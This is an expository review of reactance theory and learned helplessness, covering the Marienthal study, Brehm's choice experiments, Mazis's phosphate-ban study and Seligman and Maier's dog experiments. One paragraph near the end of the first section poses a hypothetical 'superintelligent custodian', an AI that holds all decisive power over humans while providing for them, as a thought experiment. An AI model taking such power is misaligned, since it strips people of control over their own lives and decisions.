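# Resistance and Helplessness After the Loss of Personal Freedom

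## Two theories of how people respond to lost control

Psychology has two well-known accounts of how people respond when they lose a freedom they took to be theirs, such as a job, a say over their own money or the right to come and go. According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm put forward in 1966, the loss motivates people to get the freedom back, and they push harder. According to the theory of learned helplessness, which grew out of experiments on dogs in the late 1960s, people who find that nothing they do makes any difference stop trying, and may not start again even when action would work. The two accounts seem to contradict each other, and psychologists have been trying since the 1970s to work out when each one holds.

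A man in the Austrian village of Marienthal went through something like both responses. The village depended on a textile mill that closed in 1929. A team from Vienna studied the village between November 1931 and May 1932, when unemployment affected about three-quarters of the families, according to the University of Graz's page *The Marienthal Study*. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes a father of two who had studied, worked and got on in life. He was so sure of his abilities that when the lay-offs began, he did not believe he could lose his job. In his first year out of work he wrote 130 job applications and received no replies. By the time the researchers met him, he had not written one all year, and he worried about the cost of postage. "It can't get better, only worse," he told them. He spent half of each day in bed to save on breakfast and heating, and he hardly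 ever left the house.

The case can't show whether reactance gave way to helplessness, though it may have. Incomes in Marienthal had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages, so the man was poor and probably underfed as well as powerless, and any of these might keep someone in bed. He may also have stopped buying stamps because he correctly believed that no employer within reach was hiring. To tell these possibilities apart, psychologists needed a definition of control precise enough to use in an experiment, and a way to take control away without changing anything else.

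### What it means to have control

The obvious measure of control is how often an action works. Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, who developed the helplessness theory, thought this was only half of what a person needs to know, because things also happen without anyone's help. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, therefore compare two probabilities: the chance of the outcome if the person acts, and the chance of the same outcome if the person does not. There is control when the two differ:

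p(outcome | act) ≠ p(outcome | no act)

Suppose a tenant's heating keeps failing. The probability that it comes back by evening is 0.5 on days when she calls the landlord and 0.2 on days when she doesn't. Her calls raise the probability by 0.3, so she has some control, though far from complete. If the probability were 0.5 whether or not she called, her calls would make no difference. She couldn't distinguish the two cases by counting only how often the heating came back after a call, because it would come back half the time in both.

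A person also has control when an action makes an outcome less likely. If a spiteful landlord fixes the heating only when nobody pesters him, the tenant has control because she can choose not to call. An outcome is *uncontrollable* when it is equally likely whatever the person does, including every available action she hasn't tried. The man in Marienthal had good evidence that letters did not get him a job, but much weaker evidence that nothing he could do would get him one.

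Under this definition, a person can lack control even when the outcome is good. A tenant whose heating works on 95 evenings in 100 regardless of what she does is warmer than the tenant with the responsive landlord, but she has no control over her heating. Early evidence on whether this kind of lack of control does any harm was thin. Maier and Seligman report experiments in which pigeons that had received food regardless of what they did were later slower to learn to press a treadle for it than pigeons that had first worked for their food. They take this as a possible parallel to helplessness after shock, but warn that many of the experiments they review allow other explanations.

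People act on their own estimates of these two probabilities, which they form from experience. Their *expectation of control*, meaning how likely they think it is that their own action can bring about the outcome they want, may therefore be too high or too low. The man in Marienthal presumably started with an expectation that was too high. Learned helplessness, in the strict sense, is the opposite error. After experiencing outcomes they could not control, a person fails to act, or fails to learn to act, in a situation they could control.

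### The three-group design

The standard experiment to isolate the effect of losing control uses three groups. Members of the first group get something unpleasant that they can stop. Each member of the second group, called the "yoked" group, is paired with a member of the first and gets the same thing for the same length of time, but can do nothing about it. The third group gets no treatment. Afterwards, everyone faces the same new task, which they can master.

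Seligman and Maier first used the design with dogs in 1967, and others soon adapted it for people. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) had students listen through earphones to a loud tone 45 times, for up to five seconds each time. Students in the first group could stop the tone by pressing a button four times. The yoked students had the same button and heard the same instruction, that they could do something to stop the tone, but their button did nothing. After each tone, a red light came on to show them that it had stopped by itself. All the students then moved to a new task, a box with a sliding knob, where any of them could stop the tone by sliding the knob to the correct side, or prevent it by doing so quickly enough.

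If the yoked students do worse at the box than their partners, the noise cannot be the reason, since both heard the same noise. As a baseline, Hiroto and Seligman played a third group the same tones and asked them only to listen. The yoked students therefore differed from the baseline in having tried and failed to stop the noise, not in how much of it they heard. In this field, *debilitation* means doing worse on the later task than people who had no uncontrollable experience, and *facilitation* means doing better.

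Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, complain that studies of "uncontrollable" stress often leave out the group with control and compare stressed subjects only with unstressed ones. Such a comparison cannot separate the effects of having no control from the effects of the stress itself. Some effects do come from the stress alone. For example, rats lose part of their preference for sugar water after electric shocks, and they lose just as much when they can switch the shocks off.

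Even the full design can show that control makes a difference without showing how. Perhaps the yoked subjects learn that they are powerless, and this makes them passive. Or perhaps prolonged unpleasantness makes anyone passive, and the subjects with control avoid becoming passive because they learn that they have control. Maier and Seligman originally held the first view, but in the 2023 paper they hold the second, based on research on rat brains.

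### The unsolvable-problem procedure

The other standard procedure uses cards and dishonest feedback instead of noise. In Hiroto and Seligman's version, each card showed two patterns side by side. Each pattern was a letter, A or T, in black or white, large or small, inside a circle or a square. The experimenter claimed to have picked one of these features as the correct one. The student had to say which side of the card contained it, and heard "correct" or "incorrect" after each choice. With honest feedback, most students could work out the feature within ten cards.

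The unsolvable version had no correct feature. The experimenter read the answers from a script with five "corrects" and five "incorrects" in every run of ten. The overall chance of hearing "correct" was 0.5 whichever side the student chose, which resembles the tenant's situation with the second landlord. At the end of each run, the student guessed the feature, and the experimenter said the guess was wrong.

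The students then had 100 seconds to solve each of 20 anagrams, all of them solvable. The letters were always scrambled in the same order (ULATF for "fault", for instance), so a student who noticed the pattern could solve the rest quickly. The researchers measured how many anagrams each student failed, how long the answers took, and how many attempts the student made before noticing the pattern.

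Hiroto and Seligman first gave students three unsolvable problems. Those students did somewhat worse on the anagrams than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the experiment with four problems, they found clear debilitation. Each group had only eight students, so the two results may differ only by chance rather than because of the fourth problem. A later experiment, *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, deliberately varied the amount of failure by comparing students who had faced none, one or four unsolvable problems.

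The procedure is inexpensive and harmless, which helps to explain its popularity, but it tests more than lost control. Students who get an unsolvable problem also fail repeatedly in front of an experimenter who keeps telling them they have failed. They found this more frustrating than noise they could not stop (average ratings of 5.3 and 3.6). They also tended to think both that the problem had no solution and that they lacked the ability to solve it, which are different explanations for failing. By the early 1980s, a series of articles was questioning whether people have to perceive a lack of control for the later deficits to appear. In *Cognitions, affect, and behavior following uncontrollable outcomes*, Silver, Wortman and Klos (1982) reviewed the methods of the experiments to judge whether this challenge was sound.

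The laboratory loss is also very small. A student who cannot solve a card puzzle has lost a few minutes' success at a new task they will never repeat, whereas the man in Marienthal had lost his livelihood. Hiroto and Seligman admitted that they did not know whether any of the helplessness they produced persisted outside the laboratory.

### The puzzle of the mid-1970s

Reactance theory and helplessness theory make opposite predictions about a student who has just failed four of these problems and is given the first anagram. If reactance theory is right, the failures have threatened something the student expected to be able to do, so the student should work harder to get it back and perform better (facilitation). If helplessness theory is right, the student has learned that effort does not affect success, and should try less, be slower to notice when an approach works, and perform worse (debilitation).

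The helplessness experiments of the time mostly found debilitation, but the researchers' own descriptions contain traces of the other response. The typical helpless student, as Maier and Seligman portray him, works hard on the first anagram, trying many arrangements of the letters before his time runs out. After more failures, he seems to abandon each anagram after about a minute. Later still, he slowly solves six in a row and finally sees the pattern, so the passivity is not permanent. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but neither theory by itself explains why the effort comes first.

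Another difficulty is that both theories make claims about effort, but the anagram test measures performance. When Hiroto and Seligman asked their students how hard they had tried, the groups gave similar answers, including the groups that had done badly. People may misremember how hard they tried, or may not like to admit that they gave up. Still, a test score is only indirect evidence of whether someone gave up or fought back.

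In 1975 Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed that both theories are right but at different times, with people resisting at first and becoming passive as their attempts to regain control keep failing. In a later study of how people cope, the sociologist Peggy Thoits wrote that whether people give up or try harder was still being debated and that the experimental evidence was inconsistent. She also noted that both sides expect people who still see a bad event as controllable to try to solve it. People's responses therefore depend heavily on how long they keep seeing the event as controllable after they have lost control of it.

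That question is especially stark under a *superintelligent custodian*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans that keeps them alive and provided for while holding all decisive power. People's actions would affect neither their supply of food and shelter nor the outcome of large decisions, so both would be uncontrollable by the definition above, however pleasant the results. If resistance comes first and passivity later, the early years would feel like a struggle, and the calm that followed might be despair even if it looked like contentment from outside. If people gave up at once, there would be little visible struggle. If the drive to restore a lost freedom never faded, people could live in comfort and still be angry about the loss for the rest of their lives.

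## Reactance: the drive to restore a lost freedom

Brehm's theory begins with the things people believe they are free to do, whether they have done them before, are doing them now, or expect to be able to do them in the future. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the research since 1966, divides the theory into four steps. First, a person has a freedom. Second, something threatens or eliminates it. Third, this arouses *reactance*, a motivation to restore the freedom. Fourth, the person tries to restore it.

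Eyres (1974), in *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms*, gives the example of a smoker who normally buys either of two brands. One day the shop has only one of them, and instead of buying it he goes to another shop for the other brand. He would have been content with either, so he has lost only the choice between them. According to Brehm, that loss can be enough to make him go to the other shop.

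In reactance theory, a *behavioural freedom* is something a person believes they can do now or later, and feels able to do. Both conditions concern the person's beliefs, which may be wrong. A tenant who thinks her lease allows a dog can feel reactance when the landlord says no, even if the lease never allowed one. Someone who can't swim and doesn't plan to learn loses no such freedom when the local pool closes.

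A *threat* makes a freedom harder to exercise, while *elimination* makes it impossible. A landlord who grumbles about visitors threatens the tenant's freedom to have friends round, and one who changes the locks eliminates it. Brehm thought impersonal events such as accidents and shortages could also arouse reactance, as long as they took away something the person had expected to be able to do.

### Experiments on losing a choice

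Thomas Hammock and Brehm tested this in 1966 with candy bars, in an experiment that Eyres describes. People ranked nine bars by how much they liked them. The experimenters promised some of them a choice between two bars in the next room, which turned out to be their third and fourth favourites. An assistant then ignored the promise and handed over the third favourite. The experimenters asked for a new ranking, claiming that someone had recorded the first one wrongly. People who had expected a choice now ranked the bar they had received lower and the bar they had missed higher. People who had never expected a choice did not show this pattern.

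Everyone in this experiment received whichever of the two bars they had ranked higher. The people who were promised a choice and then denied it had probably lost only the act of choosing, yet their preferences still shifted towards the bar they couldn't have. Hammock and Brehm found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with children, using toys worth about a dollar.

In another early experiment, which Brehm reported in his 1966 book, participants lost an option apparently by accident. They ranked six films from written descriptions. A few days later they received a list of films to choose from, which contained either all six or only their top three. The experimenter then told each of them that their second favourite had failed to arrive. People with three films to choose from were more likely to move the missing film up their ranking than people with six, and people who had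 not expected a choice showed no such tendency. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because items near the top tend to slip towards the middle when people rank things twice.

Being denied a candy bar or a film is a small loss, and participants in an experiment might guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, tested the theory on a real ban of a household product. On 1 January 1972, Dade County in Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates. Some households had stockpiled the old detergent before the ban or smuggled it in from neighbouring counties. Seven to nine weeks after the ban began, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, which had no ban, to rate the phosphate detergent they had used most over the previous six months on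 seven qualities, each scored from 1 to 11.

The women in Miami rated phosphate detergents higher than the women in Tampa did on all seven qualities. The average ratings for stain removal were 8.00 in Miami and 6.96 in Tampa, though those for gentleness were almost the same (8.81 and 8.71). The women in Miami were also less convinced that the government should play an important part in protecting water from pollution.

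Mazis recognised a weakness in this comparison. If the new detergents cleaned less well, women who had used them for a few weeks could have come to rate the old ones more highly without any reactance. He therefore also compared women within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly reformulated all its brands without phosphates, so its customers could keep buying their usual brands. Customers of slower manufacturers had to switch. Both groups were using a new product, but the women who had to switch brands had lost more choice.

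The 44 switchers rated the new detergents lower than the 23 women who had kept their brand (6.14 against 7.41 for removing stains), and 71% of them thought the new detergents cost more to use, against 30% of the others. But the two Miami groups rated the banned detergents almost identically. Mazis thought the switchers might not have rated them higher because most women were already satisfied with their old detergent, which left little room for its ratings to rise.

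His result is not proof, because he had no ratings from before the ban and the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. People may also rate a brand lower simply because it is unfamiliar. The study is valuable mainly because it involved a real law and a product people used every week, and the results mostly went in the direction the theory predicts.

### Losses that may not count

In the candy bar experiment, some participants received a bar without ever expecting to choose, and they showed no sign of reactance. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, were explicit that a restriction causes reactance only if it reduces freedom, whether the reduction is real or implied. They therefore made sure their participants felt that they had a say before taking it away. It follows that two people can live under the same rule and only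 one of them feel reactance, because only she remembers life without it.

The theory similarly predicts no reactance when people lose a freedom they didn't know they had. If the tenant's lease allows her to sublet but she has never read that clause, the landlord can delete it without arousing any reactance. If she finds out a year later, she learns of the freedom and its loss at the same moment, without ever having counted on it. She might well be angry at the deception, but it isn't clear that her anger would be reactance under a strict reading of Brehm's conditions.

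Rosenberg and colleagues describe experiments in which people also responded to seeing or hearing about a threat to someone else's freedom. Their physical response was delayed, whereas a direct threat produced an immediate one. A person who has never had a freedom might therefore learn to resent its absence by watching someone else lose it, though the theory's original conditions do not obviously allow for this.

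Even a favour that benefits someone can arouse reactance if it creates an obligation. If a neighbour insists on mowing the tenant's lawn, she may feel that she can't refuse when he asks to borrow her car, and she may resent him for taking away that freedom. Rosenberg and colleagues accept pressure to return a favour as a source of reactance. They also report a suggestion that even a flattering label such as "mother" might arouse it if the label seems to limit what a woman can be.

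### What makes reactance stronger

Researchers have tested the severity of the threat more thoroughly than any other possible influence on the strength of reactance. Most of this work comes from the study of persuasion. In a typical experiment, some people read a health message with many words such as "must" and "should", while others read a milder version with "perhaps" and "maybe". The stronger wording reliably arouses more reactance, and sometimes the message backfires. In a 1991 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, college students drank more alcohol after a forceful anti-drinking message than after a mild one. However, readers can ignore these messages, so the results may not apply to threats that are harder to ignore, such as a landlord with a key to the flat.

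Brehm also expected people to react more strongly when the freedom is important to them. B. A. Burton tested this in a 1962 undergraduate thesis, which Eyres summarises. Burton told some participants that their choice between two tasks would reveal something about their personality, and told the others that it was only a pilot study. An accomplice posing as another participant then tried to push everyone towards one of the tasks. Those who thought the choice was revealing were somewhat more likely to pick the other task. This agrees with the theory, but the test is weak because the "important" choice had no effect on anyone's life.

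Reactance should also be stronger when a larger share of a person's freedoms is under threat. In the film experiment, losing one film out of three did have more effect than losing one out of six. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1970 study that also found this pattern and a 1975 study that did not, and say that little work followed. They found even less on Brehm's proposal that people react more strongly when nothing else can meet the same need, as when someone takes away a hungry person's only food. These gaps matter when applying the theory to prisoners or occupied populations, who lose a large share of their freedoms and have few substitutes.

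A threat to one freedom may also imply threats to others. If the landlord decides what colour to paint the tenant's bedroom, she may wonder what he will decide next. Brehm and John Sensenig found no effect of such implied threats in 1966, so they tried a stronger version. They told pairs of women at Duke University that they would write short essays on controversial issues, and that one of them would decide which side both would argue. Each woman believed her partner had been picked to decide, and received notes, supposedly from her partner, that assigned her the side she already favoured. The experimenters had written all the notes.

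Some women received a polite note that asked whether this was all right with them. Others received a blunt note that said the decision had been made. Half of the women with the blunt note expected their partner to decide only the first essay, and the other half expected her to decide all five. Before and after the note, the women marked their opinion on a 31-point scale. The results from 90 women were as follows:

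| Note | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Polite | 1.37 points further towards the assigned side |
| Blunt, one essay | 0.27 points away from it |
| Blunt, all five essays | 4.17 points away from it |

The women who expected to lose all five decisions became less attached to an opinion they already held, apparently because someone had ordered them to argue for it. The two blunt groups received identical notes, so the difference between them should come from what they expected to happen next. Among women who expected no further orders, the blunt note did not have a statistically significant effect compared with the polite one.

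Eyres doubted that the result was reactance. People who fill in the same scale twice often drift towards the middle, which looks the same as backing away from their own opinion. In a similar experiment with 100 students in Newfoundland, he added a group that received no note. A week after their first answers, these students had drifted 3.7 points, and none of the groups with notes differed reliably from them.

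This drift probably didn't happen at Duke, because the women there gave both answers in one session. When Eyres ran a second experiment in a single session, the group with no note barely moved, but he still couldn't reproduce the original finding. Students who expected one blunt note moved 3.4 points towards the assigned side, while those who expected five moved only 0.4 points. The prospect of further orders may have made the students less willing to go along, but with eight students per group, the difference could also be chance. Of the four experiments on implied threats, one clearly showed the predicted effect.

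### Ways of restoring a freedom

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21, although other things may have changed at the same time. In persuasion experiments, the equivalent is moving away from the position a message recommends, which researchers call a *boomerang effect*.

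People who can't do this may restore the freedom indirectly. Someone who can't get served, for example, might encourage friends to drink. They may also become hostile toward whoever is responsible. In Eyres's first experiment, students who expected their partner to make all five decisions rated her as less competent than did students who expected her to make only one. He had not predicted this, and suggested that criticizing the partner might have been an outlet for reactance. But the women at Duke found the sender of the blunt note about as likeable and competent as the sender of the polite one, so hostility doesn't seem necessary for reactance.

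The restricted thing often becomes more attractive, as the missing candy bar and film did, and the thing imposed in its place may become less attractive. In a 1963 experiment, schoolchildren ranked a set of toys and expected to keep whichever one they chose. A week later, the experimenter told each child that, according to another child, he "has to choose" the toy he had ranked first. That toy fell in the child's new ranking, although nobody had taken it away or made it worse.

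None of these shifts in preference brings back what was lost. If reactance is a motive to restore freedom, it is hard to see what it accomplishes when restoration is impossible. Participants in Sensenig and Brehm's study had to argue the assigned side whatever they thought, and had no reason to expect that their partner would ever learn their opinion. Changing their minds could only make the essay harder to write. Sensenig and Brehm proposed that the women were restoring the one freedom they had left, which was to think what they liked. On this view, when people can't regain their freedom to act, reactance changes what they believe and feel instead.

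Brehm's later work on motivation suggests instead that reactance should be weakest both when restoring a freedom is trivially easy and when it is hopeless. According to *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025), he came to hold that the strength of a motive depends on how much the goal matters multiplied by how difficult it is to reach, up to the point where the person considers it impossible. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a freedom matters to someone at 8 out of 10. If she could restore it with one phone call (difficulty 1), her motivation would be 8. If it would take a long court case (difficulty 9), her motivation would be 72. Once she decides that no court can help her, her motivation collapses.

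If this is right, it is puzzling that people wanted the candy bar and film more after they were gone. Perhaps the participants did not regard the loss as final, since the experimenter could still relent. Or perhaps people can go on wanting something after they have stopped working to get it. The elimination experiments measured preferences, which take no effort to change, whereas Brehm's later theory is about effort. No one in those experiments had to do anything difficult to recover the lost option, so the results cannot show how long people would have kept trying. Wortman and Brehm's account of failed attempts to regain control is about this kind of effort.

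### Measuring reactance

Brehm originally thought that nobody could measure reactance directly, and for decades researchers inferred it from outcomes such as boomerang effects or changed preferences. This made the theory hard to test. If a banned product became more attractive, they concluded that the ban had aroused reactance, and if it did not, they could say that the ban had aroused none.

In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four ways of describing reactance. The description that best fit their data was anger and negative thoughts so intertwined that it made sense to treat them as one thing. Researchers now often measure the anger with four questions, but they disagree about how to measure the thoughts. Some have people write down their thoughts for others to code, and some ask people to rate their own. Rosenberg and colleagues report that a later meta-analysis supported the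 combined measure.

Because Dillard and Shen had designed their measure for persuasion experiments, a group of researchers developed the Salzburg State Reactance Scale for a wider range of situations. Its ten questions cover emotional response, negative attitudes and aggressive intentions. Members of the same group also recorded people's heart rates as they faced legitimate or illegitimate restrictions. They concluded that reactance involves both an immediate bodily response and slower thinking about the threat.

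Other questionnaires treat reactance as a personality trait, with items such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". In a recent study, a message that described COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more reactance than one that called it voluntary, but only in people who scored high on such a questionnaire. Critics argue that these questionnaires explain little of people's behaviour and may measure a tendency towards negative emotion rather than reactance.

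Brehm defined reactance as a motivation to restore freedom, but Schumpe and Leander observe that the standard measures record thoughts and emotions. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know when resistance ends. A tenant who has given up all hope of getting her flat back may still be furious with the landlord and think badly of him, so she would score high even though she has stopped trying. A researcher could tell her apart from a tenant who is preparing a lawsuit only by observing what each of them does.

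Benjamin Rosenberg and Jason Siegel (2021) nonetheless used these measures to study how uncertainty affects reactance, drawing on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's argument that people can find freedom frightening and want to escape it. As Rosenberg and colleagues summarise the study, people showed the most reactance to a controlling message when they had felt safe and certain beforehand. When they had felt uncertain, they showed no more reactance to a controlling message than to a supportive one.

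This finding matters because serious losses of freedom often come with uncertainty. Someone who has just lost a job doesn't know how long their savings will last, and may be readier than usual to accept instructions. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, people facing the most serious losses could react less strongly than the importance of those losses would suggest. But the study tested responses to messages, and participants already felt uncertain before the threat. Uncertainty caused by losing a freedom could have a different effect.

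### Reactance, frustration and the need for autonomy

Frustration and reactance can both make people angry at an obstacle. People feel frustrated when something stops them from getting what they want, but losing a freedom can cause reactance even when they do get it. The candy bar participants received the bar they had ranked higher, and the women at Duke only had to argue for what they already believed. In ordinary life the two usually occur together, which makes field studies hard to interpret, since a Miami shopper with greyer laundry has lost both clean clothes and a choice of detergent.

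Reactance also differs from a general need for autonomy, although the two are harder to separate. People may need to feel that they run their own lives even if they never have, so those who have never had a choice can lack autonomy. But they should not feel reactance if they never expected to choose. The candy bar participants who were never promised a choice had no more say than the others, and their preferences did not shift.

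Schumpe and Leander argue that the need for autonomy drives reactance. In their account, reactance is behaviour directed at the goal of autonomy or personal control, and a specific freedom is a means to that goal. They base this on goal systems theory, which describes how people connect goals and means in memory. When one means serves several goals, people see it as less effective for each of them. When it serves one goal but harms another, the theory predicts that it will seem more effective for the goal it serves. For example, ice cream seems more enjoyable the worse it is for a person's diet.

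The principle set out in the paper *Counterfinality* offers an explanation for why forbidden things are attractive. If a teenager's parents ban a drug, taking it now harms her goal of obeying them, and that harm makes the drug seem a better way to enjoy herself. *Counterfinality* applies the principle to Miami, where using the old detergent now meant breaking the law, as an alternative explanation for why women there rated it higher than women in Tampa did. The principle fits that comparison, but it doesn't explain why the two groups in Miami disagreed about the new detergent, since the law applied equally to both and they gave the forbidden one the same ratings.

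If people want autonomy, and a particular freedom is only one way to get it, offering them another way should weaken their reactance. Schumpe and Leander cite an experiment in which people read a threatening message about skin cancer. Those offered a choice of sunscreen or protective clothing reported less reactance than those offered only one option. In another experiment, environmental activists watched a video of a violent protest. Those who also saw peaceful forms of activism supported the violent group less, but the researchers did not measure reactance.

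The same idea suggests that people may react to a loss in one part of life by demanding freedom in another. Leander and colleagues gave American gun owners a mental task they were bound to fail, and afterwards they were more in favour of expansive rights to carry guns. The original theory doesn't predict this very naturally, because failing a task is not a restriction on guns. The result makes more sense if the gun owners were trying to recover a general feeling of control.

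Schumpe and Leander distinguish between restricting one means to a goal and restricting all of them. A tenant who can't paint her bedroom may be satisfied if she can choose the furniture. If the landlord also controls the furniture, the visitors and the locks, she has no comparable choice left and may have no way to act on her reactance. The original theory predicts a very strong reaction to such a broad loss, but according to Brehm's later account of motivation, she will resist only as long as she believes she can still regain her freedom.

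## Helplessness: giving up after control is lost

Psychologists discovered learned helplessness by accident. In the 1960s Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, were training dogs to associate a tone with an electric shock. As Baratta and colleagues recount, most of these dogs later failed to learn to jump over a barrier to escape a shock, which dogs normally learn easily.

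Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, investigated why dogs given inescapable shocks later failed to jump away from shocks they could escape. The dogs still failed when the tone was left out. Stronger shocks didn't make them jump either, as they should have if the dogs had simply got used to shocks. Dogs paralysed with the drug curare during the inescapable shocks also failed later, so the cause wasn't a movement learned during those shocks that interfered with jumping. Overmier and Seligman suggested that the dogs had learned they were helpless.

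### The dog experiments

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested this idea on 24 dogs in three groups of eight. Two groups spent about an hour and a half strapped into a cloth hammock, where each dog received 64 shocks to its hind feet. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel beside their head. Dogs in the second, called the yoked group, had the same panels and received shocks of the same average length, but their panels did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

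A day later, every dog went into a box with two compartments and a shoulder-high barrier between them. Some of the lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier within those ten seconds, or end it by jumping later. If it hadn't jumped within a minute of the signal, the shock stopped by itself. Each dog had ten trials:

| Experience in the hammock | Average time to jump | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
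|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not stop | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Dogs that had been able to stop the shocks did about as well as dogs that had received none, so the shocks alone can't explain why the yoked dogs failed. Seligman and Maier excluded two dogs that never learned to use the panels, which might have made the group that could stop the shocks look better than it was. But one of them later escaped normally in the box, and the other was too ill to test on the same schedule.

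The yoked dogs did not give up immediately. In the hammock they pressed the panels at first, and typically stopped after about 30 shocks.

In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they went into the hammock, where nothing they did stopped the shocks. They pressed the useless panels more than dogs without this experience, and they escaped normally when they returned to the box. A later group of nine received shocks in the box that they couldn't stop, and these dogs did not press the panels more. Earlier success therefore made the dogs try harder when they lost control and protected them from becoming passive afterwards. Seligman and Maier called this protection *immunization*.

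Maier and Seligman later counted about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969. About two-thirds did not learn to escape, the other third seemed completely normal, and none fell in between. Among several hundred dogs that had received no earlier shocks, about 5% failed to learn. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained why some still learned after inescapable shocks and why others failed to learn without them.

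How long the passivity lasted depended on what happened after the first session in the hammock. After a single session, dogs were passive if first tested a day later but normal if first tested after two days. But when Seligman and Maier waited a week and retested the six passive dogs from their first experiment, five still failed to escape every time. Those dogs had already failed to escape during an earlier session in the box, which may have prolonged the effect. Repeated sessions in the hammock also produced passivity that lasted at least a week.

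The dogs were still physically able to jump. Some crossed the barrier between trials, and a dog that had sat through shock after shock would often bound across when someone opened the door at the end. To teach three still-passive dogs that crossing ended the shock, experimenters removed the barrier and dragged them from side to side on leashes. The dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 of these crossings before they began to move on their own, but then they recovered fully.

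### The original explanation

In Maier and Seligman's original theory, an animal or person who encounters an uncontrollable outcome comes to expect that their actions won't affect it. This expectation then changes how they behave, even in a new situation where action would work.

They described three deficits. The *motivational* deficit is that people make fewer attempts because they have lost part of their reason to try, the expectation that trying will help. In a 1971 experiment, students who had received inescapable shocks later sat through shocks they could have stopped. When asked why, 60% said they had no control over the shocks, so trying was pointless.

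The *learning* deficit, which Maier and Seligman called cognitive, is being slow to notice when an action works. About a third of the helpless dogs jumped the barrier successfully after a few trials and then went back to taking the shock, whereas ordinary dogs usually kept jumping after one success. In a test of this deficit in people, students sorted cards against the clock while the experimenter secretly decided when time was up. Before each new round, they rated their chances of succeeding. Students who had previously heard noise they couldn't stop hardly changed their ratings after a success or a failure, as if one result had no bearing on the next, while other students changed theirs much more.

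The *emotional* deficit is distress, which Seligman thought changed over time. A traumatic event first causes fear. If the person learns to control the event, the fear fades, but if they learn that they can't, depression replaces it. The animal evidence was mixed at first. In a 1958 experiment, monkeys that could prevent shocks by pressing a lever developed fatal stomach ulcers, while their yoked partners did not. However, the experimenters had given control to the monkeys that pressed the lever soonest, and these may have been the most anxious. When Jay Weiss assigned rats to the groups at random, those without control had more ulcers.

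Maier and Seligman describe a study that comes closer than the dog experiments to the loss of an established freedom. In 1969, Charles Stroebel trained rhesus monkeys to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and also controlled noise, light and mild shocks. He then pulled the lever back so they could see it but not press it, and exposed them to no further physical stress. At first the monkeys responded frantically. Later they became weak and listless, neglected their fur, and stopped working reliably on other problems. Wortman and Brehm proposed the same sequence for people, but Stroebel's study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the decline came from losing the lever.

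In this theory, helplessness comes from expecting to have no control, even if that expectation is false. David Glass and Jerome Singer played students an unpleasant mixture of voices and office machines. Some students could switch it off. Others had a button that they believed would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them not to use it, and none of them did. Believing they had control was enough to protect this second group, who did just as well on later tasks as the students who had actually controlled the noise.

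### Helplessness in people

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) adapted the dog experiment for students, using loud noise instead of shocks. Most of those who had been unable to stop the noise later sat passively through noise they could have stopped. Students who generally believed luck determined what happened to them became helpless more easily than those who believed they controlled it. Students also tended to do poorly on the second task if Hiroto told them it depended on chance, even if they had not first heard uncontrollable noise.

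Hiroto and Seligman then asked whether helplessness spreads from one kind of task to another. They ran four experiments with 96 students, pairing each type of lost control (noise or card puzzles) with each later test (the sliding knob or anagrams). Students who had failed to stop the noise did worse at both the knob and the anagrams. Students who had failed at the puzzles did worse at the knob, but they did clearly worse at the anagrams only when a fourth puzzle was added.

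The spread of helplessness between such different tasks is hard to explain as a habit of sitting still, which might interfere with moving a knob but not with unscrambling a word. Students without control also rated the noise about as unpleasant as those who could stop it did (3.9 versus 3.7 out of 7). But the students knew that both tasks belonged to the same experiment, so the spread may have depended on their connecting the two.

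Critics often complain that these effects are small. In *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*, Hejka (1994) quotes a 1979 review by Miller and Norman, who noted average response times of 8 and 7.3 seconds in Hiroto and Seligman's study and doubted that such a small difference mattered. Hejka also cites Anthony Winefield's 1982 observation that no human experiment had matched the effects in animals, and thought this was still true in 1994.

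The 0.7-second figure is doubtful. Hiroto and Seligman showed the average times only as bars on charts, but they printed how much the times varied within each group. For students who went from the noise to the knob, the standard deviation was about 1.9 seconds both with and without control. With eight students in each group, a difference of 0.7 seconds could easily be chance, yet Hiroto and Seligman reported a statistically significant difference (p < 0.02). The gap would have to be about two seconds to reach that level, on a test that cut off at ten seconds. Miller and Norman may have taken their numbers from a different comparison.

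Even a two-second effect is much milder than a dog lying down under a shock, but the dogs may be unusual. Rats given uncontrollable shocks learned to end a later shock about as quickly as untreated rats when one bar press was enough, and failed only when the task required three. In most species, uncontrollable shocks make animals respond less but don't make them completely passive.

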